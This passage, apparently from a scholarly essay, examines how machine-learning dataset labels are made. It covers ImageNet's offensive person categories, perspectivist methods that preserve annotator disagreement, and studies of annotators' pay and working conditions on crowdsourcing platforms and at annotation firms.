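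The number of votes required also affects what researchers conclude about models. One team rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the published procedure, and Hardt and Recht report that every model did substantially worse on the new photographs. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) trace much of the difference between the two sets to how the team combined the votes. Stricter and looser thresholds for agreement produced very different collections.

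### ImageNet's categories for people

The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories for people, because WordNet has that many sets of words for them, and some are insults. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, describes a photograph of a young man drinking beer, which ImageNet labelled "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac, boozer, lush, soaker, souse". A photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini had a similar string of words for a promiscuous woman as its label.

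Each string is a WordNet set, and so also a list of search terms. The insults therefore came from WordNet, not from the annotators. The procedure relied on annotators to reject photographs that did not fit, but they had no sound way of judging from a photograph whether a stranger was an alcoholic. Majority voting doesn't help here, because ten people can't judge this from a photograph any better than one can.

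Paglen, an artist, also trained a program on these categories and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. People uploaded portraits and received the closest label. Some got "woman" and one got "microeconomist", but many got racist labels, according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019).

ImageNet's makers responded in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). They judged 1,593 of the categories potentially offensive and another 1,081 too hard to recognise by sight, which left at most 158. They added that the competition's 1,000 categories were unaffected, since the only three for people were inoffensive and easy to picture. Wired (2019) reported that real-world applications typically used models trained on this smaller set. The insults therefore strongly suggest that hardly anyone had examined the full database, but they are poor evidence that widely used models had learned them.

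Crawford and Paglen objected to the insults, but they also doubted that anyone should classify people by appearance in this way at all. The makers concede part of this in their second test, which removes categories such as "alcoholic" because they aren't visible, whether or not the word is rude. But the test leaves the method in place for the remaining categories. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) published, the two critics welcomed the removals as a first step and questioned how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues.

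It is uncertain how large a part the critics played in the removals. Paullada and colleagues describe the removals as a response to the essay, but the ImageNet team told Wired that they were part of an "ongoing" effort. Paglen's complaint that nobody had examined the categories for ten years is harder to answer, since anyone could have read the WordNet list from the start.

### Why data work gets little attention

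The low prestige of dataset work may explain why people rarely looked for these problems, if they were so easy to find. Hutchinson and colleagues note that conferences celebrate new models, while papers solely about datasets rarely get through review at leading venues. Researchers often do careful data work unpaid, on top of their normal jobs.

Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of this in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, using prepared topics but leaving room to follow up. All worked on applications in which mistakes could seriously hurt people, such as medicine. The researchers asked where the data came from, how the practitioners judged its quality, what later went wrong and what their organisations rewarded.

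Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes a series of later failures, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Practitioners often noticed the problem only after deployment, when repairs were expensive. The percentages describe a selected group recalling their own difficulties, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI projects fail. The reasons practitioners gave are more useful than the percentages. They said that they got credit for models, and that many of them had little training in collecting data or working with the experts who supplied it. The study interviewed people who use and commission labels, so it describes annotators mainly through those people's accounts.

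For *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) gathered about 500 computer vision datasets and analysed the publications behind 114 of them to see how creators justify their decisions. They concluded that creators valued efficiency over care, universal coverage over attention to context, impartiality over any account of how their own position affected the data, and work on models over work on data.

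ImageNet's 2009 paper fits this description fairly well. It reports the scale, accuracy and diversity of the images, and treats disagreement among annotators as a quality control problem. But published papers are an imperfect guide to practice. A team may leave out a careful discussion with its annotators for lack of space, or describe precautions it hardly took, so Denton and colleagues also wanted interviews and observation.

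### Archives, laboratories and psychology experiments

In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Jo and Gebru look for better ways to collect machine learning data by studying archives, which have long had to decide whose records to keep. An archive typically begins with a mission statement and a collection policy, then looks for material that fits. Paullada and colleagues say Jo and Gebru charge machine learning with a "laissez-faire" attitude to collecting data, and quote a data scientist from another study who said, "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

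Jo and Gebru draw lessons from archives about consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. A collection policy for ImageNet's pictures of people would have required someone to explain why the database needed a category of alcoholics before searching for photographs of them. The comparison with archives is weaker for categories such as walruses and keyboards, and Jo and Gebru limit it to data about people and culture. Archivists also appraise material slowly, and a team that worked this way on every category could hardly have collected three million images in half a year.

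For *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021), Jaton did fieldwork in a computer science laboratory, where he followed a group designing a program for saliency detection, or finding the parts of an image that attract people's attention. The group thought the existing reference data, or ground truth, oversimplified the problem. Before they could build a better program, they had to choose new images, have crowdsourced annotators mark them, and turn the marks into a new ground truth.

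Jaton found that the group in this project defined its problem by making the ground truth, rather than collecting data for a problem it had already defined. Until the group had decided which marks counted, nobody could call a program's output right or wrong. As he puts it, "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". One laboratory can't show how common this is, and saliency suits the argument unusually well because it is a fact about viewers. People can construct a ground truth and still be constrained by the world. The ImageNet team chose to ask about walruses, but the correct answer still depended on what each photograph showed.

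Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, compare annotation with laboratory psychology. Psychologists give participants artificial tasks on a computer, then generalise to everyday thinking. Their participants have come mostly from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"), so results that supposedly describe everyone may only describe American students. Machine learning generalises in a similar way when it treats a few annotators' judgements as those anyone would make.

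Smart and colleagues argue that in data annotation, people in poorer countries label much of the material from and about richer ones, using categories that the clients supply. They call this possible reversal an "inverse WEIRD" effect. An annotator in Nairobi might sort photographs of Americans into US census racial categories, which she has never used in daily life. Her labels would mix her own perception with a foreign government's classification, and the dataset wouldn't show which was which.

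The paper is a theoretical synthesis and doesn't measure the effect. Its picture of the workforce is also uncertain because companies often keep figures on annotators private, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The argument is most plausible for social categories. Where annotators live probably affects how they label a groom more than how they label a walrus, because weddings differ from place to place.

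### The objection that engineers already do this

Engineers do not always take the dataset as given. The best evidence about ImageNet's labels came from Tsipras and colleagues, who are engineers. Engineers also rebuilt the test set and counted the label errors. Hardt and Recht, who are machine-learning researchers too, devote a full chapter of their textbook to the history of datasets.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed by experiment that the leading question affected nearly 40% of the photographs, and that changing it reduced the confusion. A historian could not have learned this from documents alone, though a careful reader of the voting procedure that Deng and colleagues published in 2009 might have guessed that a leading question would produce too many yeses.

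But their study examines only some of the choices behind the dataset, namely the search, the question and the votes, and how these affect models. It does not analyse who the annotators were or whether different people would have answered differently. Annotators in the study are "non-experts", paid $0.20 for a grid of photographs and $0.08 for a classification task, and the researchers did not vary the pay to see whether it mattered. Their gold questions were photographs with known ImageNet labels, so the researchers relied on the same labels they were investigating. This probably did little harm, because the pass marks were lenient.

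The study also takes the 1,000 categories as given. It can show that annotators confuse "rifle" with "assault rifle", but not why both are on the list or whether a photograph should have only one label. Engineers could investigate some of what it leaves out with further experiments, such as giving the same task to people in different countries or at different rates of pay.

Establishing other points takes documents and interviews, whoever does the work. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that making datasets is a form of engineering, which people should judge by its purpose and document accordingly. Three of them, Hanna, Denton and Smart, had also written the call for a genealogy, so the two camps overlap. Hardt and Recht explain the 118 dog breeds partly by a piece of history that relabelling the dogs could not have revealed: computer vision researchers at the time were interested in telling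 many similar categories apart.

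## The view that an annotator's background belongs in the data

The history of a dataset can explain which labels annotators had to choose from, but not why two annotators with the same categories and the same comment choose differently. Perspectivists, most of whom work in language technology, want to keep such differences instead of correcting them as errors. They argue that disagreement among annotators about offence, politeness or harm carries information about people, and that taking a majority vote discards this information.

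### Disagreement as information

An influential early version of the argument concerned medical text rather than offence. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked annotators how medical sentences relate two highlighted terms, for instance whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another said that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators disagreed about this one because it only hints that antibiotics treat typhus. Their disagreement is useful because it shows that the sentence is vague, and a program shouldn't learn from it as if it were clear.

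To measure each sentence's clarity, they collected labels from about 15 people and divided the number of votes for the most popular answer by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. A sentence on which all 13 annotators agreed scores 13/√(13²) = 1. Another, whose three answers got 4, 3 and 4 votes, scores 4/√(16 + 9 + 16) = 0.62 and counts for less in training.

Aroyo and Welty also distrust detailed guidelines. One set required annotators to treat geographical relations as static, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital as placing her there. Rules like this raise agreement by making people choose labels they don't believe.

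An annotator's background can affect how they label a sentence. One sentence mentioned a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease without saying what it was. Medical experts marked it as causal because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. Untrained annotators read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support this claim, and perspectivists don't need it. The annotators disagreed about what a sentence expressed, but there can still be a fact about whether antibiotics treat typhus.

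### Lived experience and the platform

Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, apply the argument to people's social backgrounds. They make two points about annotators.

The first argument for this view is that lived experience affects how people label, and sometimes amounts to expertise. One example is research by Patton and others on tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, where labelling well took knowledge of local language and gang activity. Few people on a crowdsourcing platform have this knowledge, so the rest could outvote them if labels were decided by majority. Such experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. Waseem found in 2016 that feminist and anti-racist activists labelled hate speech differently from crowdsourced annotators.

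The annotator's relation to the platform and the client also matters. According to a 2015 survey by Berg, for every hour of paid work, annotators on crowdsourcing platforms spend 18 unpaid minutes on things like looking for tasks, and 94% have had work rejected or not been paid for it. They also tend to assume that the client knows best, so when an item is ambiguous, they try to guess what the client would say.

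Some researchers think that clients influence labels more than annotators' backgrounds do. This is awkward for perspectivism, because a dataset can preserve every annotator's label and still record guesses about what the client wants instead of the annotators' own views.

Denton and colleagues don't want personal judgement in every dataset, and they accept the prescriptive approach for a platform that needs labels based on its own policy.

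### Keeping the labels

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions of the view. Weak perspectivism collects many people's labels but still reduces them to one per item. Snow and colleagues' averaging of ten ratings per headline fits this definition, as does weighting votes by reliability. Strong perspectivism, the version that engineers dispute, keeps all the labels through training or testing. Usage varies, though, and *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) uses "weak perspectivism" to mean just preserving the separate labels.

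Strong perspectivism requires disaggregated data. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail that a client can publish:

1. One final label per item.
2. The share of annotators who chose each label, which reveals that people disagreed but not who.
3. Each annotator's labels under an anonymous number, so that others can see whether the same people keep disagreeing.
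4. The same, with information about each annotator's background, values or experience.

They recommend the third level, and the fourth where a client can publish it responsibly. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, they found that 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. This suggests that the majority label represents many annotators badly, but it's hard to say how badly, because annotators rarely chose any of the emotions studied, which tends to lower kappa, and some of the 27 may have worked carelessly.

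### Predicting each annotator's answer

Engineers can use disaggregated data to train a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had marked the posts as hate speech or not, and about three of them had marked each post.

Their system combines one shared language model with 18 small final layers, one for each annotator. The language model turns each post into 768 numbers, and each final layer turns those numbers into a yes or no. Training on a post adjusts the language model and the layers of the annotators who labelled that post, so each layer learns one person's habits and the language model learns from everyone's labels.

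To compare this with an ordinary model, the researchers took a majority vote of the 18 predictions. The vote scored 59.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed hate speech against false alarms, while a model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. This may be because voting before training adds noise. If different people label two posts containing the same insult, the majority may call one hateful and the other harmless. But on the Reddit emotions, neither method was clearly better.

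The spread of the predictions may be the more useful result. It matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a website could use it to send the most divisive comments to a human moderator.

The F1 comparison treats the majority label as the right answer, which is odd for a perspectivist study. The researchers also tested the predictions against individual labels, but *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that most perspectivist papers still rely on aggregated labels for evaluation. Organisers have tried to change this with a series of competitions in predicting disagreement. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the third covered a broader range of tasks than the second but attracted fewer participants. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven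 leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, argue that the usual idea of ground truth still leads researchers to treat disagreement as technical noise.

A separate layer for each annotator also becomes impractical with thousands of people, or with people who label only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group one output. It reports better results than both majority labels and separate models of individuals. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes another solution, in which a single shared model represents each annotator as a list of numbers.

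### Choosing a jury

A website that can predict how each annotator would judge a comment still has to decide whether to remove it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the website choose which annotators' predicted judgements count towards that decision.

The user fills twelve jury seats, either by choosing particular annotators or by specifying traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. The software predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment. It then draws 100 random juries that fit the description, averages the ratings within each, and returns the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. The jury's makeup can depend on the topic, for example with more women judging comments about women's issues.

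The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. They asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of these. On average, the juries' decisions differed from a standard model's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones the original annotators had disagreed about more. This doesn't show that the juries' decisions were better. Some of the changes may also come from using a different kind of model, since the researchers didn't compare two juries using the same model.

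An invented comment shows how the three methods can differ. Under a video of a new councillor, someone writes, "She speaks so well for someone who grew up in public housing." Suppose a dataset has 100 annotators, 20 of whom grew up in public housing. Of those 20, 15 would call the comment offensive, as would 16 of the other 80. Suppose the model predicts these judgments correctly. A forum for public housing tenants gives eight of its twelve jury seats to people who grew up in public housing.

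| Method | Votes for "offensive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all annotators | 31 of 100 | Not offensive |
| Annotator-level prediction | 15 of 20 and 16 of 80 | A 31–69 split, with a record of who is on each side |
| Chosen jury | 8 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.20 = 6.8 of 12, on average | Offensive |

In practice, perhaps three of the 100 would label the comment. If the client picked them at random, there would be a 23% chance of a majority for "offensive", so two nearly identical comments could easily get opposite labels.

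The jury's verdict is also fairly fragile. About 59% of the juries that fit the forum's description would vote "offensive" by a majority, and another 27% would tie. If the forum had given people from public housing four seats instead of eight, the average number of votes for "offensive" would fall to 3 + 1.6 = 4.6, and the verdict would be "not offensive".

### The objection that somebody still has to choose

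The forum cannot determine from the dataset whether to give them four seats or eight. Gordon and colleagues accept that a user could exclude an affected group or fill a jury with racists, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy.

They reply that a majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, without anyone having chosen this. In their dataset, 74% of a comment's annotators were White on average. They want companies to publish their juries so that people can object to them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority voting is neutral, but publishing a jury doesn't show that it's the right one. The tenants might say that they should decide because the comment insults people like them, and someone else might say that this makes them too involved to judge it fairly.

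Fleisig and colleagues think perspectivists too often avoid such questions. They want researchers to say whether everyone's view counts equally or some people know more, and which disagreements are acceptable. Annotators might reasonably label a picture "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Such a line is much harder to draw for hate speech. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap in fairness tests of these models, since most studies report differences between groups without saying what a fair result would be.

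Fleisig and colleagues point out that giving every user a personal model could reinforce misinformation the user already believes, so someone would still have to decide when to personalise.

Predicting each annotator's labels separately can even make things worse for minorities. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a client could use the predictions to find the annotators who most often disagree with the majority, then give those annotators less weight to improve the model's score. An ordinary majority vote would at least count their labels equally.

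### The objection that this stereotypes people

Another objection is that jury seats treat people as samples of a demographic group. In the invented example, five of the 20 annotators from public housing didn't find the comment offensive. Assuming that any one of the 20 shares the group's typical view would be an ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about an individual from facts about a group.

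Gordon and colleagues reply that their model predicts each individual's ratings, so it allows people in the same group to disagree. On their scale from 0 to 4, the standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a version given only annotators' groups, and to 0.61 for the full version, which was also given each annotator's identity. Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. But a user who fills seats by group still relies on the group to supply a certain kind of opinion.

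*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticizes most perspectivist work for reducing disagreement to a single social characteristic. One answer is to collect more relevant information. Fleisig and colleagues mention people's use of social media and whether they see toxic comments as a problem, which both help predict how they label hate speech. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses what people reveal about themselves. But the more a dataset records about its annotators, the easier they are to identify.

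Models can also learn only from how people label, without using personal information. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 such methods on 46 English datasets. They measured how often other annotators gave a different label to the same item as each annotator. The methods made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, but the researchers found no evidence of larger errors for those who had labelled fewer items. Perspectivist models therefore seem to work least well for dissenters, whose views they are supposed to preserve. Part of the reason may be that some of these annotators were clicking at random rather than expressing a view, which makes their labels impossible to predict.

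### The objection that some disagreement is carelessness

Perspectivists accept that some labels are just mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and others in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In 2021, Basile and colleagues listed how to separate subjectivity from error as an open problem.

Aroyo and Welty had already proposed a test for low-quality annotators. They set aside the least clear sentences, then look for annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at finding low-quality annotators. The test wouldn't flag the two dissenters in the earlier example about sarcasm, because they agree with each other, but it could flag someone who is the only person in the pool with a particular background.

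Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated. This usually catches people who click at random, while an annotator who disagrees with everyone else can still pass. It may miss someone who misunderstands the guidelines the same way each time. The researchers also recommend gold questions so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about the answer.

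Looking at the reasons for a label can help. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies how people understand the unstated connection between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. It examines the cues behind each label by hand to estimate how much of the variation came from mistakes and how much from different interpretations. This is slow, but it can distinguish an annotator who flagged the public housing comment because it implies that tenants usually speak badly from one who thought the councillor was insulting somebody.

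## The view that clients and working conditions decide the labels

Perspectivists want to preserve each annotator's own view, but Denton and colleagues warned that an annotator may instead be guessing what the client wants. Some sociologists and labour researchers therefore focus instead on the clients who choose the categories, the managers who explain them, and the platforms that can expel annotators who apply them incorrectly.

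These researchers argue that annotators' working conditions are unjust and that these conditions alter the data. They often make both claims in one sentence, but either could be true without the other. Snow and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per label on Mechanical Turk, and the combined labels matched the experts' well, but that didn't make the pay fair. Even a well-paid annotator has to choose from the client's list of labels.

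### Three annotation projects

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at an annotation firm in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia. They watched people work, sometimes joined in, and held 24 interviews. They spoke to annotators, to managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and to staff at a Berlin company that buys labels for its own product.

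Both firms practise "impact sourcing", which means hiring from poor or vulnerable groups and selling the work at competitive prices. The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 people at its office there, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them a steady wage of $1.70 an hour, then Argentina's legal minimum. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. It paid the freelancers, almost all of them refugees from the Middle East, by the picture.

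Annotators in Sofia marked damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. They picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and recorded its type and severity. The firm's founder believed the client was building an app for insurance claims. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work every day, didn't know what the labels were for. He hadn't asked, because the client's instructions contained all he needed. When the annotators' labels were visibly inconsistent, he called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours.

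Not knowing the purpose may matter when the guidelines don't cover a case. A scratch that is cheap to repair and a dent that makes a door unsafe could each count as "severe", depending on what the client wants to predict. An annotator who knew about the insurance app could make a sensible guess instead of having to ask.

In one unusual job, the Buenos Aires firm's client supplied no categories. The client, a large local company, had given several annotation firms the same trial and planned to hire the best. Each firm had to count and classify the vehicles driving into a petrol station, using categories its annotators invented. At the Buenos Aires firm, three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked from an hour of video. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They also had to decide whether an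 SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

Although they could have answered these questions however they liked, they worried about what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. The reviewer recalled being entirely sure of her reading on an earlier project until the client corrected it, when she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

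To save time, each annotator counted only one type of vehicle. The quality analyst noticed that nobody could check the counts, and that the client wouldn't pay for a second opinion. That decision about cost left only one annotator's labels for each category, so an engineer couldn't calculate a kappa and a perspectivist had no disagreement to preserve.

The last project, again in Sofia, was for a company developing facial recognition for phones. Annotators drew a box around each face in what looked like people's private photographs, and labelled its sex, age group and "ethnicity". The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Almost all the annotators came from the Middle East, but none of these categories obviously fits a Syrian or an Iraqi.

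The researchers repeatedly asked how anyone could tell these things from a photograph. The question puzzled Ali. He zoomed in on the skin around one person's eyes to show how he recognised someone over 65, and said that everything was clear. Nobody on the team had raised any doubts about the project with him.

### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues explain these reactions with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power. This is the authority to impose a way of classifying the world so that it seems legitimate and natural, and people stop noticing that anybody chose it. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary because nothing in the world requires these particular categories, and they serve the interests of whoever was able to impose them. Arbitrary categories need not be random, and they may suit a client's product very well.

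Annotators at the two firms usually found the categories self-evident. They also usually thought it obvious that the client should settle doubtful cases, because the client knew the product and was paying for the work. Even people who disliked a category tended to accept that the paying client should decide.

Annotators therefore took their doubts to people above them. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question asked a reviewer, who could pass it up to the team leader, and from there it could go to the quality department and then the client. Annotators seldom settled a case by debating it among themselves or by comparing labels they had given separately. Managers and annotators at both firms defined quality roughly as doing what the client expects.

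When three annotators agree, they may all have got the answer from the same team leader, in which case the dataset contains one person's decision three times.

The theory is hard to test with this evidence, though. Ali found the face categories obvious, and the researchers read this as a sign of the client's power. If he had objected, they could have read that as a sign of power too, since he would have had to use the categories anyway. A simpler explanation for the car parts is that doors and tyres are easy to tell apart. The faces support Bourdieu better, because nobody can reliably tell from a photograph whether a stranger is 64 or 66, yet the annotators felt sure. A stronger test would give similar annotators the same photographs with a different list, or no list, and see which distinctions they drew.

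The fieldwork has other limits. The researchers chose firms that hire vulnerable people partly because they expected conflicts over power to be more visible there. Both firms required confidentiality agreements, and the car client asked the researchers not to reveal its exact labels, so readers can't judge whether its categories were reasonable. Many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English, and one colleague sometimes interpreted for another, which may be one reason they raised so few doubts. Above all, the researchers didn't compare labels, so while they show how people at two firms decided what to write down, they don't show how the data would have differed under another arrangement.

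### Bias or power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) turn these observations into a criticism of their own field in a later essay, *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*. Researchers who find a skewed dataset usually call the problem "bias" and often look for its source in the annotators' opinions. Miceli and her coauthors ask them to study the people with power over the data instead, an approach anthropologists call "studying up".

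Their opening example is Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 its software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as fake, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. An engineer looking for bias would add more Indigenous names to the training data. That would probably help, but it wouldn't settle who decides what a real name is, or whether Facebook needs the rule.

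The essay applies the same reasoning to annotators. Methods for correcting annotators' biases assume that annotators are free enough to put their own opinions into the data. According to the essay, many aren't, because they need the job and risk losing it if they don't follow instructions. It says this dependence limits their ability to question instructions, and so affects the dataset.

This is a useful correction to both engineers and perspectivists, who tend to treat a label as the annotator's own judgement, whether mistaken or sincere. But the essay supports it with interviews about people's lives, such as one with a retired Venezuelan whose monthly pension was worth one dollar. She clearly depended on the work, but the essay includes no labels that could show whether this changed how she labelled. Annotators can also bring their own prejudices to a task while obeying the client on most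 points, so evidence of the client's power over a dataset doesn't rule out annotator bias.

### Guidelines that come with a threat

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examine the labels more directly by studying the instructions given to annotators. They collected 210 instruction documents from the Argentine firm and from three crowdsourcing platforms operating in Venezuela, and held 55 interviews with annotators, managers and clients. Some of these interviews also appear in the 2020 study, so the newer study is more an extension of it than an independent confirmation.

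Many categories came straight from the United States. One task sorted faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, categories that made little sense to many of the Latin Americans labelling them. "Foreign language" meant any language except English. An annotator who labelled pictures of bathrooms kept making mistakes because she and the client had different ideas of what counted as a shower.

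The clearest examples of a client's definition replacing an annotator's involve hate speech. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator, said that his client wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the client would mark his work wrong. The researchers themselves found a task in which clients had told annotators not to label a type of content as racist, even though it included a plainly antisemitic cartoon.

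Some of the documents also contained threats to ban annotators from a task, or withhold their pay, for inaccurate answers, where "accurate" meant matching the answer the client considered right. One included a statement that the client valued annotators' individual opinions, but ended with a warning that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. This is a bad way to collect opinions, because an annotator with an unusual but sincere view can't know whether the client will treat it as an opinion or as low quality.

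A ban could be very costly. The Venezuelan annotators earned about $20 a week on average, when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income. The platforms paid out only after an annotator had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. Miceli and Posada call this wage theft.

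Annotators on the platforms couldn't send feedback to clients. At the Argentine firm they could raise concerns with their managers, but these rarely reached the client. This seems hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, which describes a chain of questions that ended with the client. Perhaps questions about how to apply a category were passed further up the chain than objections to the category itself.

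Most of the instructions were in English, and most of the Venezuelan annotators knew little of it, so some wrote guides in Spanish for their colleagues, with translations, examples and advice on avoiding bans. These guides probably make the work better and fairer, but they could also make annotators' mistakes more alike, because everyone who follows a guide will interpret vague rules as its author did.

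### What people earned on Mechanical Turk

The injustice claim is supported by firmer numbers, at least for one platform. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses logs instead of workers' recollections. The logs came from a browser plugin, installed by 2,676 workers, that recorded when they accepted and submitted each task. The logs cover 3.8 million tasks, including surveys as well as labelling, from September 2014 to January 2017.

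Dividing pay by time is harder than it sounds, because people often accept several tasks at once so that nobody else can take them. Someone who accepts two short tasks at noon and submits them at 12:01 and 12:02 has worked for two minutes, but adding the two intervals gives three. The researchers therefore calculated the hourly wage in three ways:

| Method | Median person's hourly wage |
|---|---|
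| Add up the time from accepting to submitting each task | $1.77 |
| Count overlapping time only once | $2.11 |
| Count overlapping time once, and include gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 |

By the simplest method, about 4% of people averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage in the United States.

People earned nothing for the 12.8% of tasks they gave up on, which took 32% of all the hours in the logs. That share probably overstates the time they spent working. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds but the mean was over six minutes, so some people may have left a task open and gone away. The logs don't show whether people gave up because of confusing instructions, a broken page, boredom or something else.

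The average client paid $11.58 an hour, so workers' low earnings don't mean that nearly all clients paid badly. This average gives a client with one task as much weight as the largest client in the data, who had posted 405,709. Some clients posted a great deal of low-paid work, which lowered what people actually earned. Pay also varied with the type of work. Copying out text from images paid a median of $1.13 an hour, and evaluating videos paid $10.30.

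The people in the study had chosen to install the plugin, and Hara and colleagues point out that the most experienced workers may not have done so. The researchers also didn't know where people lived, so they could use the American minimum wage as a comparison but couldn't assume it legally applied to everyone. Still, the figures are low enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

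The plugin didn't save the content of the tasks, so the researchers couldn't calculate how accurate anyone's labels were. They argue that clients should care about low wages because poor conditions go with low quality and high turnover, but they cite earlier research for this. Their own data support only the claim about pay.

### Earning the right to better work

New workers on Mechanical Turk can't simply choose the better-paid tasks, because clients can restrict a task to people who have already completed a certain number of tasks. In the plugin data, tasks with this restriction paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) asked how much badly paid work it took to qualify.

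He found that clients often required 5,000 approved tasks. Amazon's blog used that number in three of the four posts that mentioned the restriction, and 10,000 in the other. He searched Reddit to find out how long this took, and people reported anything from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months.

Kummerfeld based this estimate on a few online discussions. He describes the work as full-time in his summary, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, for a total of almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. At the median hourly wage of $1.77 that Hara and colleagues measured, a worker would earn about $345 for 195 hours, compared with about $1,414 at the American minimum wage. A researcher who pays fairly but requires 5,000 approved tasks therefore relies on other clients having already underpaid the same workers.

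Clients use the restriction because they think experience predicts good work, so Kummerfeld tested whether it does. He divided people into 15 groups by the number of tasks they had completed and the share that clients had approved. About 15 people from each group rated the sentiment of short texts, and a similar number marked which phrases in a document referred to the same person or thing.

The share of approved work mattered a great deal. On the harder task, marking phrases, fewer than a quarter of people scored well if clients had approved less than 99% of their work. The number of completed tasks mattered less. Among people with the best approval records, those who had completed more tasks did steadily better at marking phrases, but on sentiment the least and most experienced groups did better than those in between. Kummerfeld concludes that clients could lower the required number of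 completed tasks to 2,500 without losing much quality.

With 15 people in a group, one person more or less changes a result by almost seven percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance. Many people also left after seeing the harder task, so the groups were partly self-selected. The test does show that clients can check a hiring rule instead of assuming it works. But it scores people against existing labels, so it can't show whether the rule keeps out people with a different outlook.

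### How clients choose annotators and set pay

For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with a class of graduate students to interview 52 clients who had commissioned AI work on crowdsourcing platforms. The interviews took place between November 2022 and January 2023. Thirty-eight of the clients wanted the work for research and 14 for commercial products, and 46 had used Mechanical Turk. The researchers found them through online forums and the students' and teachers' contacts, and don't regard them as representative.

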